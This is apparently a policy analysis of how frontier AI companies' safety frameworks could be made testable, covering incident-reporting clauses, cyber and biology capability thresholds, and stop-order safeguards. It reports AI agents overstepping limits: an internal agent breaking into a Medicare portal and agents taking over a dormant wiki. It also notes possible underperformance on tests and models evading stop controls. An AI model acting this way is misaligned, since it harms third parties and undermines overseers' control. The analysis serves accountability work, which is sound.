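The exception doesn't apply just because a number is hard to produce. ISO/IEC define performance as a "measurable result" and add that it can relate to qualitative as well as quantitative findings, so a structured judgement by named reviewers can count. A company that invokes the exception should publish its reason and the date on which it will reconsider.

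A larger limitation is that each organisation sets its own objectives under ISO 42001, so a company could conform while setting easy ones. The standard's definition of an audit also includes internal audits. OpenAI writes that ISO 42001 informs its approach to frontier risks, which is a weaker claim than saying it conforms to the standard.

For evidence, Campos and colleagues propose a risk register, which the company keeps up to date for its own staff. For each risk, it would list an owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, both indicators, the control each risk level requires, and a plan of action. Outsiders would need access to the register, or to a public version of it, to use it as proof.

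### Five questions for any clause

A reader who has only the finished text can test it by asking who acts, what triggers the action, when it is due, what record will show that it was done, and who judges whether the company complied.

Two OpenAI documents are useful test cases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to reporting incidents to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" once it has determined that they are reportable. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI added a voluntary scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the scheme's deadlines and review process.

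| Question | Frontier Governance Framework, on incidents | Misalignment reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI's response teams | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams |
| On what trigger? | An incident that OpenAI determines is reportable | A case that an employee flags and investigators think suitable for disclosure |
| By when? | The legal deadline, where one exists | 6 or 12 business days; no fixed date for complex cases |
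| What record? | No log specified | A published report |
| Who judges? | OpenAI, and a regulator where the law applies | OpenAI |

The first document takes its reporting deadline and recipient from the law. That is reasonable for incidents the law covers, but it leaves other incidents without a deadline or a recipient. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and Reuters reported that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework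 within weeks* points out that the episode did not fit neatly into either category.

The second document sets fixed deadlines, but only for the easier cases. Incidents that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these incidents "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline, even though delay does the most damage when there is an outside victim.

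A clause that answers all five questions could read as follows.

> If a person or an automated monitor flags evidence that one of our models, released or not, has entered, changed or used another organisation's computer system without permission, our head of incident response will warn that organisation and its national cyber security agency within 72 hours of the flag, even if we have not finished investigating. A warning counts once a named person at each has acknowledged it. We will search the records of every agent run for such evidence within 14 days of the run. For each case we will log, in a single time zone, the times of the model's action, the flag, each warning and each acknowledgement. Every three months an outside auditor will compare the log with a sample of raw agent records and publish the number of late searches and late warnings. If the auditor finds a sixth case within 12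 months, or a warning more than seven days late, we will keep our agents off the internet until the auditor confirms that we have fixed the cause.

This is much longer than the original sentence, mostly because it rules out ways to comply on paper while leaving the victim uninformed.

### Testing the clause on the Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a Services Australia portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

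On November 23, at a senator's request, Australia's government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the timeline, with times given in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10.

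| When the clock starts | Date in Australia | Days until the email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19 | 83 |
| OpenAI documents the incident | August 12 at the latest | At least 29 |
| OpenAI finishes checking the facts | Not public | Unknown |

News reports, such as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), usually give the first figure as 84 days, counting from June 18. Early morning on June 19 in Canberra was still June 18 in California, so the 84 days probably combine a Californian start date with an Australian end date. One day makes no difference to the complaint against OpenAI, but it could determine whether a company missed a 72-hour deadline, so the clause requires a single time zone.

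The choice of starting point matters far more. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. If the clock started only after that work was finished, OpenAI might have been on time. OpenAI took at least 29 days from discovery to give notice. But if the clause only counted from discovery, a company could avoid the deadline by not looking for break-ins. If the clock started at the break-in, a 72-hour deadline would have expired before OpenAI could meet it, because OpenAI did not learn of this break-in until 54 days after it happened. The clause therefore has one clock for finding the break-in and another for warning the victim.

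OpenAI would have missed both deadlines. The search was due by July 3, and the company documented the incident about 40 days later. The warning was due by August 15 at the latest and went out 26 days after that, which would have triggered the suspension. This case would also have used 83 of the year's 100 unwarned days.

It seems that OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a provisional warning well before September and let the agency check it. The agency confirmed the weakness four days after reading the email, with help from its own penetration testers, who break into systems to find faults, though it had the advantage of working from OpenAI's findings. Checking first does have some merit, because early warnings will include false alarms, and Australia's public service minister, Katy Gallagher, said that the inbox in question attracts hoaxes.

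OpenAI's choice of recipient was also a problem. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, which staff check once a day. They opened the email at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers weaknesses the company finds in other people's software, states that the company will generally follow the recipient's own procedure for receiving reports. It is unclear whether OpenAI was applying that policy here, but the agency had set up the inbox for such messages. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable and said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

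Under the clause, an unread email would not have counted as a warning. The clause would also have required a separate warning to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, by August 15. The directorate learned of the break-in on September 15, and Services Australia took the portal offline about half an hour later. The prime minister's office heard on September 19. No promise by a developer could have sped up that last stage, which depended on the government's own procedures.

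The test also shows that the clause misses failed attempts. The clause covers entering, changing or using a system, so the agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare would go unreported. Requiring reports of failed attempts would help potential victims but could overwhelm agencies with reports of trivial probes. A company might reasonably report trivial probes in monthly batches.

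The words "released or not" matter as well. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework was already public when the agent broke in, but it applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so the framework may not have covered the incident.

### Objections to precision

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, argued in 2019 that principles alone do not bind conduct. Besides their principles, doctors have legal duties to patients and answer to bodies that can discipline them, and AI developers had no equivalent. His argument is a good reason to turn principles into clauses, but a clause that sets a deadline or requires a log also binds nobody if the company is free to ignore it. OpenAI's disclosure policy is fairly specific about procedure, requiring, for example, that a security engineer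 review each report before it goes out. Yet OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from the policy, and denies that it can "form the basis for reliance by any party".

Precision at least makes a breach visible, so auditors, customers and courts can act on it. The company can strengthen the commitment by giving someone else control over part of the consequence. In the example, it can't put its agents back online until the auditor agrees.

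A second worry is that companies will game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people have to hit it. A company facing a 72-hour deadline could discourage staff from flagging anything, send warnings too vague to use, or report so many trivial cases that the serious ones are hard to find. Some of the clause's provisions guard against this. The 14-day search penalises a company that avoids looking, and the auditor samples raw records to find cases that nobody flagged. Recipients could also rate the warnings, as Basili and colleagues' subjective metrics would allow, which would catch the vague ones.

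These measures are incomplete. A company that controls what its agents record could still keep evidence out of the auditor's sample. But the measures should be compared with an aim like "we will be transparent", which nobody can test and a company has no need to game, because nearly anything it does is compatible with that aim.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. AI changes quickly, so a precise rule can become outdated. In a biology example from Campos and colleagues, analysts might build a risk model around what an AI system learned in training, but once systems can take in long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge. A threshold based on the older risk model would miss that. OpenAI likewise expects its disclosure procedures to "change substantially" as AI automates security testing.

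Some parts of a clause go out of date sooner than others. A test score that signals danger may be out of date within months, since it depends on what models can do. A duty to warn the victim of a break-in within 72 hours doesn't depend on model capabilities, so it should be as workable next year as it is now. A developer can keep the duty in the main text and put the numbers in a dated schedule that it reviews every six months, with changes applying only to later incidents. Vague wording needs revising less often because the developer can reinterpret it in private, which is worse for everyone else.

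No list of events will cover every new kind of incident, as the German wiki showed. A sensible clause would therefore end its list with a general standard, such as any other unauthorised act that the system's owner would reasonably want to know about, and let the auditor decide what falls under it. This would still require judgement, but the auditor would exercise it instead of the company.

Finally, some people may doubt that outsiders should judge companies by these documents at all. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks are better understood as tools for improving risk management inside the company than for holding it to account from outside. They were describing the frameworks as they are and did not recommend keeping them that way, but someone could argue for doing so. Companies learn by setting ambitious targets, missing some and writing candidly about why. If every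 miss brings headlines or a fine, they will set targets they are sure to meet.

This argument is persuasive for research goals, because nobody knows in advance what a team can achieve. Anthropic publicly grades its roadmap goals without treating them as hard commitments, which is a reasonable way to handle goals of this kind. The argument is much less persuasive for warning a victim, which requires no scientific advance. A framework can contain both a short list of commitments that an outsider judges and a longer list of goals on which the company reports its own progress, as long as it labels each list.

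To learn why at least 29 days passed between discovery and warning, OpenAI would in any case have to look at the timestamps that an auditor would ask for. The documents from parliament trace the email through Services Australia almost hour by hour. OpenAI's public explanation for its own four weeks is that it was validating and investigating the facts.

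## Setting a capability threshold that outsiders can test

A capability threshold is harder to write than a deadline for reporting a break-in, which happens on a particular date. The threshold concerns what a model would enable someone to do, and ideally a company would assess that before anyone has tried. Cyberattack is the easiest severe risk to work with because attacks happen every day and testers can stage them on closed networks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main case to try to turn the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic into a common minimum that an outsider could test.

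### Capability or expected harm

| Developer and level | What crosses the cyber threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Capability |
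| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expected harm |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | No cyber threshold | – |

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's describe roughly the same danger, but the two call for different evidence. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, which testers can check on a closed network before release, though such tests don't measure how much damage would follow. Google DeepMind's concerns extra harm, which is closer to what the public cares about. To apply it, someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold and miss Google DeepMind's if, for example,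 criminals could already do the same damage with other tools.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to use both risk and capability thresholds. A company first sets a limit on expected harm, called a risk threshold. It then works out which capabilities would push harm past that limit and tests its models for them. The company uses the harm estimate to help set the capability threshold, but not to decide whether to release a particular model. This makes sense because a rough estimate can be good enough for choosing which capability to test but still far too rough for deciding on a release.

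Some of the company texts were out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. Google had replaced version 3.0 in April. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps a critical level for cyberattack, but it adds a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment. Google defines a critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route, so its thresholds mix the two types.

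Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it to be far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. This can be a sensible correction, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from relaxing the threshold just because a model reached it unless they know the old threshold, the new one and the test result.

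OpenAI's cyber thresholds date from April 2025. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its next models called for an approach beyond the current framework, and that it would revise the framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 and has not restored it in version 3.4, whose thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks only in its separate compliance framework.

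None of these cyber thresholds specifies a test or a number, so two competent outsiders could read "reasonably hardened", examine the same model and disagree about whether it had met the threshold.

### Putting a price on a capability

Anterola and colleagues translate capability into harm with a simple formula. For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

> E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it is the extra harm from that kind of attack. Adding up all the kinds gives the total.

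One example is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. It also assumes that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. If 60% of those succeed and each costs the victim $4 million, the extra harm is $12 billion. The paper calculates the harm from the other kinds of attack in the same way.

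| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Success rate of those attempts | Damage per success | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Low-skill malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
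| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The same model does less damage if fewer criminals can access it. The paper therefore multiplies the harm by an exposure factor, which it sets at 1 for public access.

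| How the company releases the model | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted customers varies because low-skilled fraudsters would rarely pass an identity check, while state hackers could pose as legitimate businesses.

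The paper's benchmark is $1 billion in damage, a figure that helps to define a catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. That is about 1.5% of the $67.9 billion in extra harm estimated under public access, so a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the extra harm under the benchmark. For a benchmark of $500 million, it would have to cut exposure to 0.74%. Filters alone would fall far short, because the paper assumes they leave 58% of the exposure.

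### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

The authors stress repeatedly that these inputs are their own illustrative estimates. Nobody has measured how many extra attacks a model like Mythos Preview would cause, and the exposure factors have no source. A company shouldn't treat 1.5% as a safety standard, or claim that it meets one by vetting its customers.

The best-supported number is the starting point of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, though it is still rough. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures on security spending. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The exposure that meets the $1 billion benchmark is about 7% at the low end of that range and 0.7% at the high end. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, but many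 victims never report.

Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to the total. Phishing and simple fraud therefore dominate the results because of how the researchers chose to divide it. Their 60% success rate against large companies comes from a simulation. When they instead multiply estimated success rates for each stage of an attack, most of which come from a ransomware study, they get 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the total to roughly $52 billion.

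Some simplifications have the opposite effect. The calculation counts only additional attempts and assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from AI. If the model also raised existing phishers' success rate from 10% to 12%, the extra harm from phishing would be about $35 billion instead of $19 billion. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing, although they use AI to filter phishing and patch flaws. In the paper's test of this assumption, defenders block every extra low-skill attack, and $18.25 billion in harm remains.

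The benchmark is also an awkward fit because SB 53 refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion consists of small frauds spread over a year. The comparison is useful only for judging scale. The finding that the extra harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is fairly robust, because the estimate would have to be about 68 times too high for the finding to be wrong.

A more serious problem is that the total depends very little on the ability the proposed threshold tests. If a model never completes a simulated attack on a company network, the authors set its contribution to attacks on large companies to zero, but the formula still produces $49.9 billion. To meet the $1 billion standard, that weaker model's exposure would have to be cut to 2%, which is hardly different from 1.5%. The harm estimate therefore gives no particular reason to set the threshold at network attacks.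 The authors accept that their trigger does not depend on the dollar figures, and they defend it on other grounds.

### A trigger based on a test range

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes all 32 steps at a rate above zero. Each run gets a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Before they start, the testers also fix the number of runs and the harness, which is the software and tools through which the model acts.

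The range was chosen using three criteria from researchers at SaferAI: a test should leave room for better models to score higher, others should have validated it, and it should be directly relevant to the risk. Cybench failed the first criterion because models now solve about 93% of it. A company that had copied Campos and colleagues' example threshold of 60% on Cybench would already need a new test.

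| Model | Release | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The argument for setting the threshold at zero is that the first completion marks a real change in what models can do. A threshold of 5% or 20% would invite a dispute over why it was not 4% or 25%. The fixed budget matters because models do better with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails every run at 100 million might succeed at a billion, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

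The harness matters just as much. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best published success rate for the full set is about 20%, while GPT-5.5 reached 81.8% on a subset with OpenAI's internal harness. An outsider who saw only one of those percentages could badly misjudge the model.

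Even the counts in the table need careful reading. The institute first reported three completions in ten for Mythos Preview and later six. If the model's true rate had stayed the same, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The average of 22 steps probably belongs to the earlier count, because with six completions the four failed runs would have averaged only seven steps, well below what the weaker Opus 4.6 managed. The seven failed runs in the earlier count would have averaged about 18.

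The small counts also make it risky to rank the two April models. Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview substantially exceeds GPT-5.5, but two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as two against six about one time in nine. Either count crosses the proposed threshold.

A threshold set at the first full completion gives little warning. Anthropic's models went from no completions to several between February and April. The average number of steps completed had been rising since November, from 11 to 16 to 22, and would have given better warning. A company could start preparing its safeguards when a model averages, say, half the steps, and require them to be in place at the first full completion.

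### When the newest models outgrow the test

The range has little room left to measure improvement, because Mythos Preview already finished the whole chain in most of its later runs. Once a model finishes the chain in ten out of ten runs, the range cannot measure how much better its successor is. Anterola and colleagues still count the range as unsaturated because the highest average is 22 of 32 steps.

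Their results stop in April 2026, and models have improved since. Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached its Critical level, would probably complete the range in most of its runs. The first completion would still be a reasonable trigger if every new frontier model reached it, because each would still need the safeguards. But it would no longer distinguish between those models, and the difficult decisions would be about a higher threshold.

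The paper anticipates this and proposes a series of thresholds. After assisted multi-step attacks, the next threshold is the independent discovery of software flaws, and the last is independent intrusion into well-defended targets. AI systems already discover flaws independently in open-source software. One project, TitanCA, reported 203 confirmed flaws that the software's maintainers had not known about. The paper suggests using the full CyberGym set to test for this level. It has no equivalent test for intrusion into hardened targets, which is where OpenAI sets its Critical threshold. The institute's range gives every model the same way into the network, so it does not test whether a model can break in from outside.

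### What ten runs can establish

Anterola and colleagues define "above zero" with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates compatible with a given number of successes. Their trigger applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero. In ten runs, two completions give a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%, and one completion gives an interval from 0.25% to 45%, so either result meets the trigger.

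A single success always puts the lower end of the confidence interval above zero, however many runs the testers make, because a model with no chance of success could not have succeeded once. Requiring the lower end to be above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one completion. One completion is good enough evidence that a model has the ability, unless the testers scored the run wrongly or the solution had leaked into the model's training data.

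Ten failures in ten runs are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the two-sided 95% interval for its success rate still reaches up to about 31%. The paper nonetheless puts the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at under 5%, based on ten failures each. Even the 15 failures of Opus 4.5 are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

Testers need 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence (one-sided). A model with a 5% chance of success on each run has a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, chance of failing all 59. With 58 runs, that chance is 5.1%, which is just too high.

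| True success rate | Chance of at least one completion in 10 runs | Chance in 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten runs of a test, and so not trigger the rule, about a third of the time. The number of runs also affects how capable a model must be to trigger the rule. With ten runs, a model has an even chance of triggering it when its true success rate is about 7%, and with 59 runs when it is about 1%. The paper recommends that testers fix the number in advance but doesn't specify what it should be. A company that chose the number itself would have a reason to choose a small one, because more runs would make it more likely to trip its own threshold.

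A better clause would make the company show that the ability is absent.

> We will treat a new model as able to attack a company network unless it fails to complete the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range in 59 consecutive runs. The institute will run the test with its published harness and 100 million tokens per run. If the model completes the range in any run, the test ends and our stronger safeguards take effect.

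This would take up to 5.9 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, though mostly for weak models, since a model with a 20% success rate would need only five runs on average to get its first completion. The clause doesn't rule out a success rate just under 5%, and at that rate an attacker who can try many companies needs only about 14 attempts to have an even chance of getting into one. The 59 failures would also be evidence only about the harness used, so testers would need to repeat the runs when someone builds a better one.

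### Why biology has no number yet

The lower thresholds for biological weapons look easier to combine than those for cyberattack, because all three companies describe a model that helps people with modest skill or resources make progress towards a weapon. Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula, using casualties instead of dollars, and concluded that it does not produce a defensible number.

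One analysis divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each to get the overall chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage and a 1% chance of getting through a difficult laboratory stage. A model that makes planning certain to succeed would double the attacker's overall chance, while one that raises the laboratory stage to 10% would multiply it by ten. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the top, and barely measure the physical stages that hold attackers back.

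Simple multiplication can also understate the danger. If an attacker has three independent ways through a stage and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Experts disagree about how many stages offer such alternatives. The physical obstacles may be shrinking too, as AI systems begin to guide laboratory work and control equipment.

Estimates of cyber risk are poor, but researchers can correct them against breach reports and observed attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record of attempts, success rates or casualties to check an estimate against. Researchers could ask experts for the missing probabilities, but they would have no way to check the answers.

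Tests of the whole process are also scarce. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without the company's models, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Both results were just under the factor of two that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small, the company reported no confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat them. A model might also have recognised the test and underperformed. In an earlier trial at the research institute RAND, attack plans that teams made with AI were not significantly more viable than plans made with the internet alone.

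Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates, accounting for the uncertainty in each. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated cases, and if the increase came from the physical stages. These expert estimates do not exist yet.

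Companies can make their wording more precise in the meantime. Anthropic conceded that, if one read its threshold in force in April 2026 literally, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace scarce specialists, of whom there might be hundreds worldwide, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. It compares the model with the best AI models of 2023. This gives a reviewer a defined attacker and baseline, but still no test. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify its evaluations in advance.

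### Measuring the pace of research instead

Automated AI research has no single victim or route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. OpenAI's threshold is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's requires progress at double the expected rate. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

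Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's factor of five amount to the same extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three. A company that moves at twice the normal speed for a year makes two years' progress, one more than usual. At five times the normal speed for three months, it makes 15 months' progress, also a year more than usual.

The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It divides the rise in a company's score by the time between the company's models and compares that rate with a fixed earlier trend.

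> speed-up = (new score − old score) ÷ (years between models) ÷ baseline points per year

The paper works through the case of Mythos Preview, which scored 161 points on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the rate of progress was 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 16.4. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of 2.66, well below the common threshold of five. The paper leaves out Opus 4.6 because it came out only two months before Mythos Preview, but using it would have raised the factor only to 3.29.

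An outsider can repeat this calculation, which is an advantage over judging whether AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration". But the threshold is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. A company that ran at three times its normal speed for a whole year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's doubling requires, without ever reaching the factor of five. The two thresholds match only for a company that speeds up by a factor of exactly five and stops after three months.

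The measure is also retrospective, because a new model's score reflects the research that produced it, not what the model will contribute to its successors. Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator relied partly on what the company expected from future models, which no formula built on past scores could have captured. A company could also lengthen the interval in the formula by delaying a release, unless auditors knew when it first had the model internally. A faster rise in scores might also come from more computing power instead of automated research. The paper argues that rapid progress makes other AI risks harder to manage whatever its cause, which is a fair reason to investigate even when nobody can explain the acceleration.

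Anthropic has changed its threshold since the quoted version. It now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much AI help and the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it equally. It also tests separately whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, which the common threshold does not cover. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

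### The case for and against a common threshold

The events of April 2026 are the best argument for common thresholds. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed the institute's cyber range. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could be just as careful without one, but outsiders would have no commitment to check its conduct against. The proposed rule would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

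Common thresholds could also stop companies from using one another's weak safeguards as an excuse. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models are already public with few safeguards, in which case its own release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google writes that its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and would like countries to agree on standards of evidence.

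The law currently gives companies little reason to converge on a shared standard. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide standard. A developer that writes a strict threshold into its framework therefore takes on a legal risk that a rival with no threshold avoids.

The most practical objection is that tests become outdated. Anthropic stopped naming its evaluations in its policy in 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Cybench's quick obsolescence supports that argument. If companies share a test, they will also all miss the dangers it doesn't detect, and they will have an incentive to train models to do well or badly on it as needed.

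Negotiation can also weaken a common threshold. For AI research, the paper looks for a level that all three companies had already accepted in some form, and the resulting limit would be less strict than Anthropic's own. The paper intends its thresholds as a minimum, so any company could adopt stricter ones. But a company under commercial pressure may ask why it should do more than the industry standard requires.

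The companies could agree on measurements before they agree on thresholds. Each could let the institute run the same tests on every major model, with the same budget, harness and number of runs, and publish the full counts. A developer that thinks the first completion is too early to act could name a higher number. Outsiders would then at least be arguing about the same evidence. To keep the tests useful, the institute could announce a replacement once most new models complete the current range, and run both for a few months so people can compare the results.

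A test of this kind measures what the model can do. Whether vetting and filters bring exposure down to 1.5%, or any other level, depends on how often impostors pass identity checks and how often users get around the filters, and the companies hold those records.

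## Safeguards, pauses and the people who decide on them

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company owes the safeguards it promised in the "then" half of its clause. An outsider can test that promise only if it states the setting it covers, the performance it requires, the test of that performance, and how often the company will repeat the test. "We will be able to stop our research models quickly" states none of them. An invented clause that states all four might read:

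> Whenever a model at least as capable as our current flagship runs in our research systems, a stop order will end its output within 35 seconds. Every three months, and after any major change to those systems, an outside engineer will issue 300 stop orders at times we do not know in advance and publish how many took longer.

This clause applies only to research systems, not to the models customers use. If all 300 orders work in time, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one order in 100 would be late. The company has to repeat the test because its software changes and a more capable model may get around a control that worked on its predecessor.

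### Safeguards that a company promises to develop later

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes its safeguard commitments partly measurable. OpenAI commits to finding a way to measure how well each safeguard works and to setting a minimum result, which it calls an efficacy threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then reviews the measurements in a Safeguards Report. However, the framework doesn't include any of the thresholds, so readers can't tell how strict they will be, and OpenAI describes its list of possible safeguards as illustrative.

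OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for models at the Critical level, and wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified them. This is much better than only promising to develop safeguards, because the longer the company takes to specify them, the longer its own development stays halted.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends commitments that start out vague. He argues that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early, then test and improve them, as they do with software. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

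OpenAI does poorly on that test for its Critical safeguards. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Almost 16 months later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it announced a revision to the framework 11 days after that. A company that wants to put off specifying a safeguard should set a date for specifying it and commit to a halt if a model that needs the safeguard arrives first.

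### OpenAI's account of November 18

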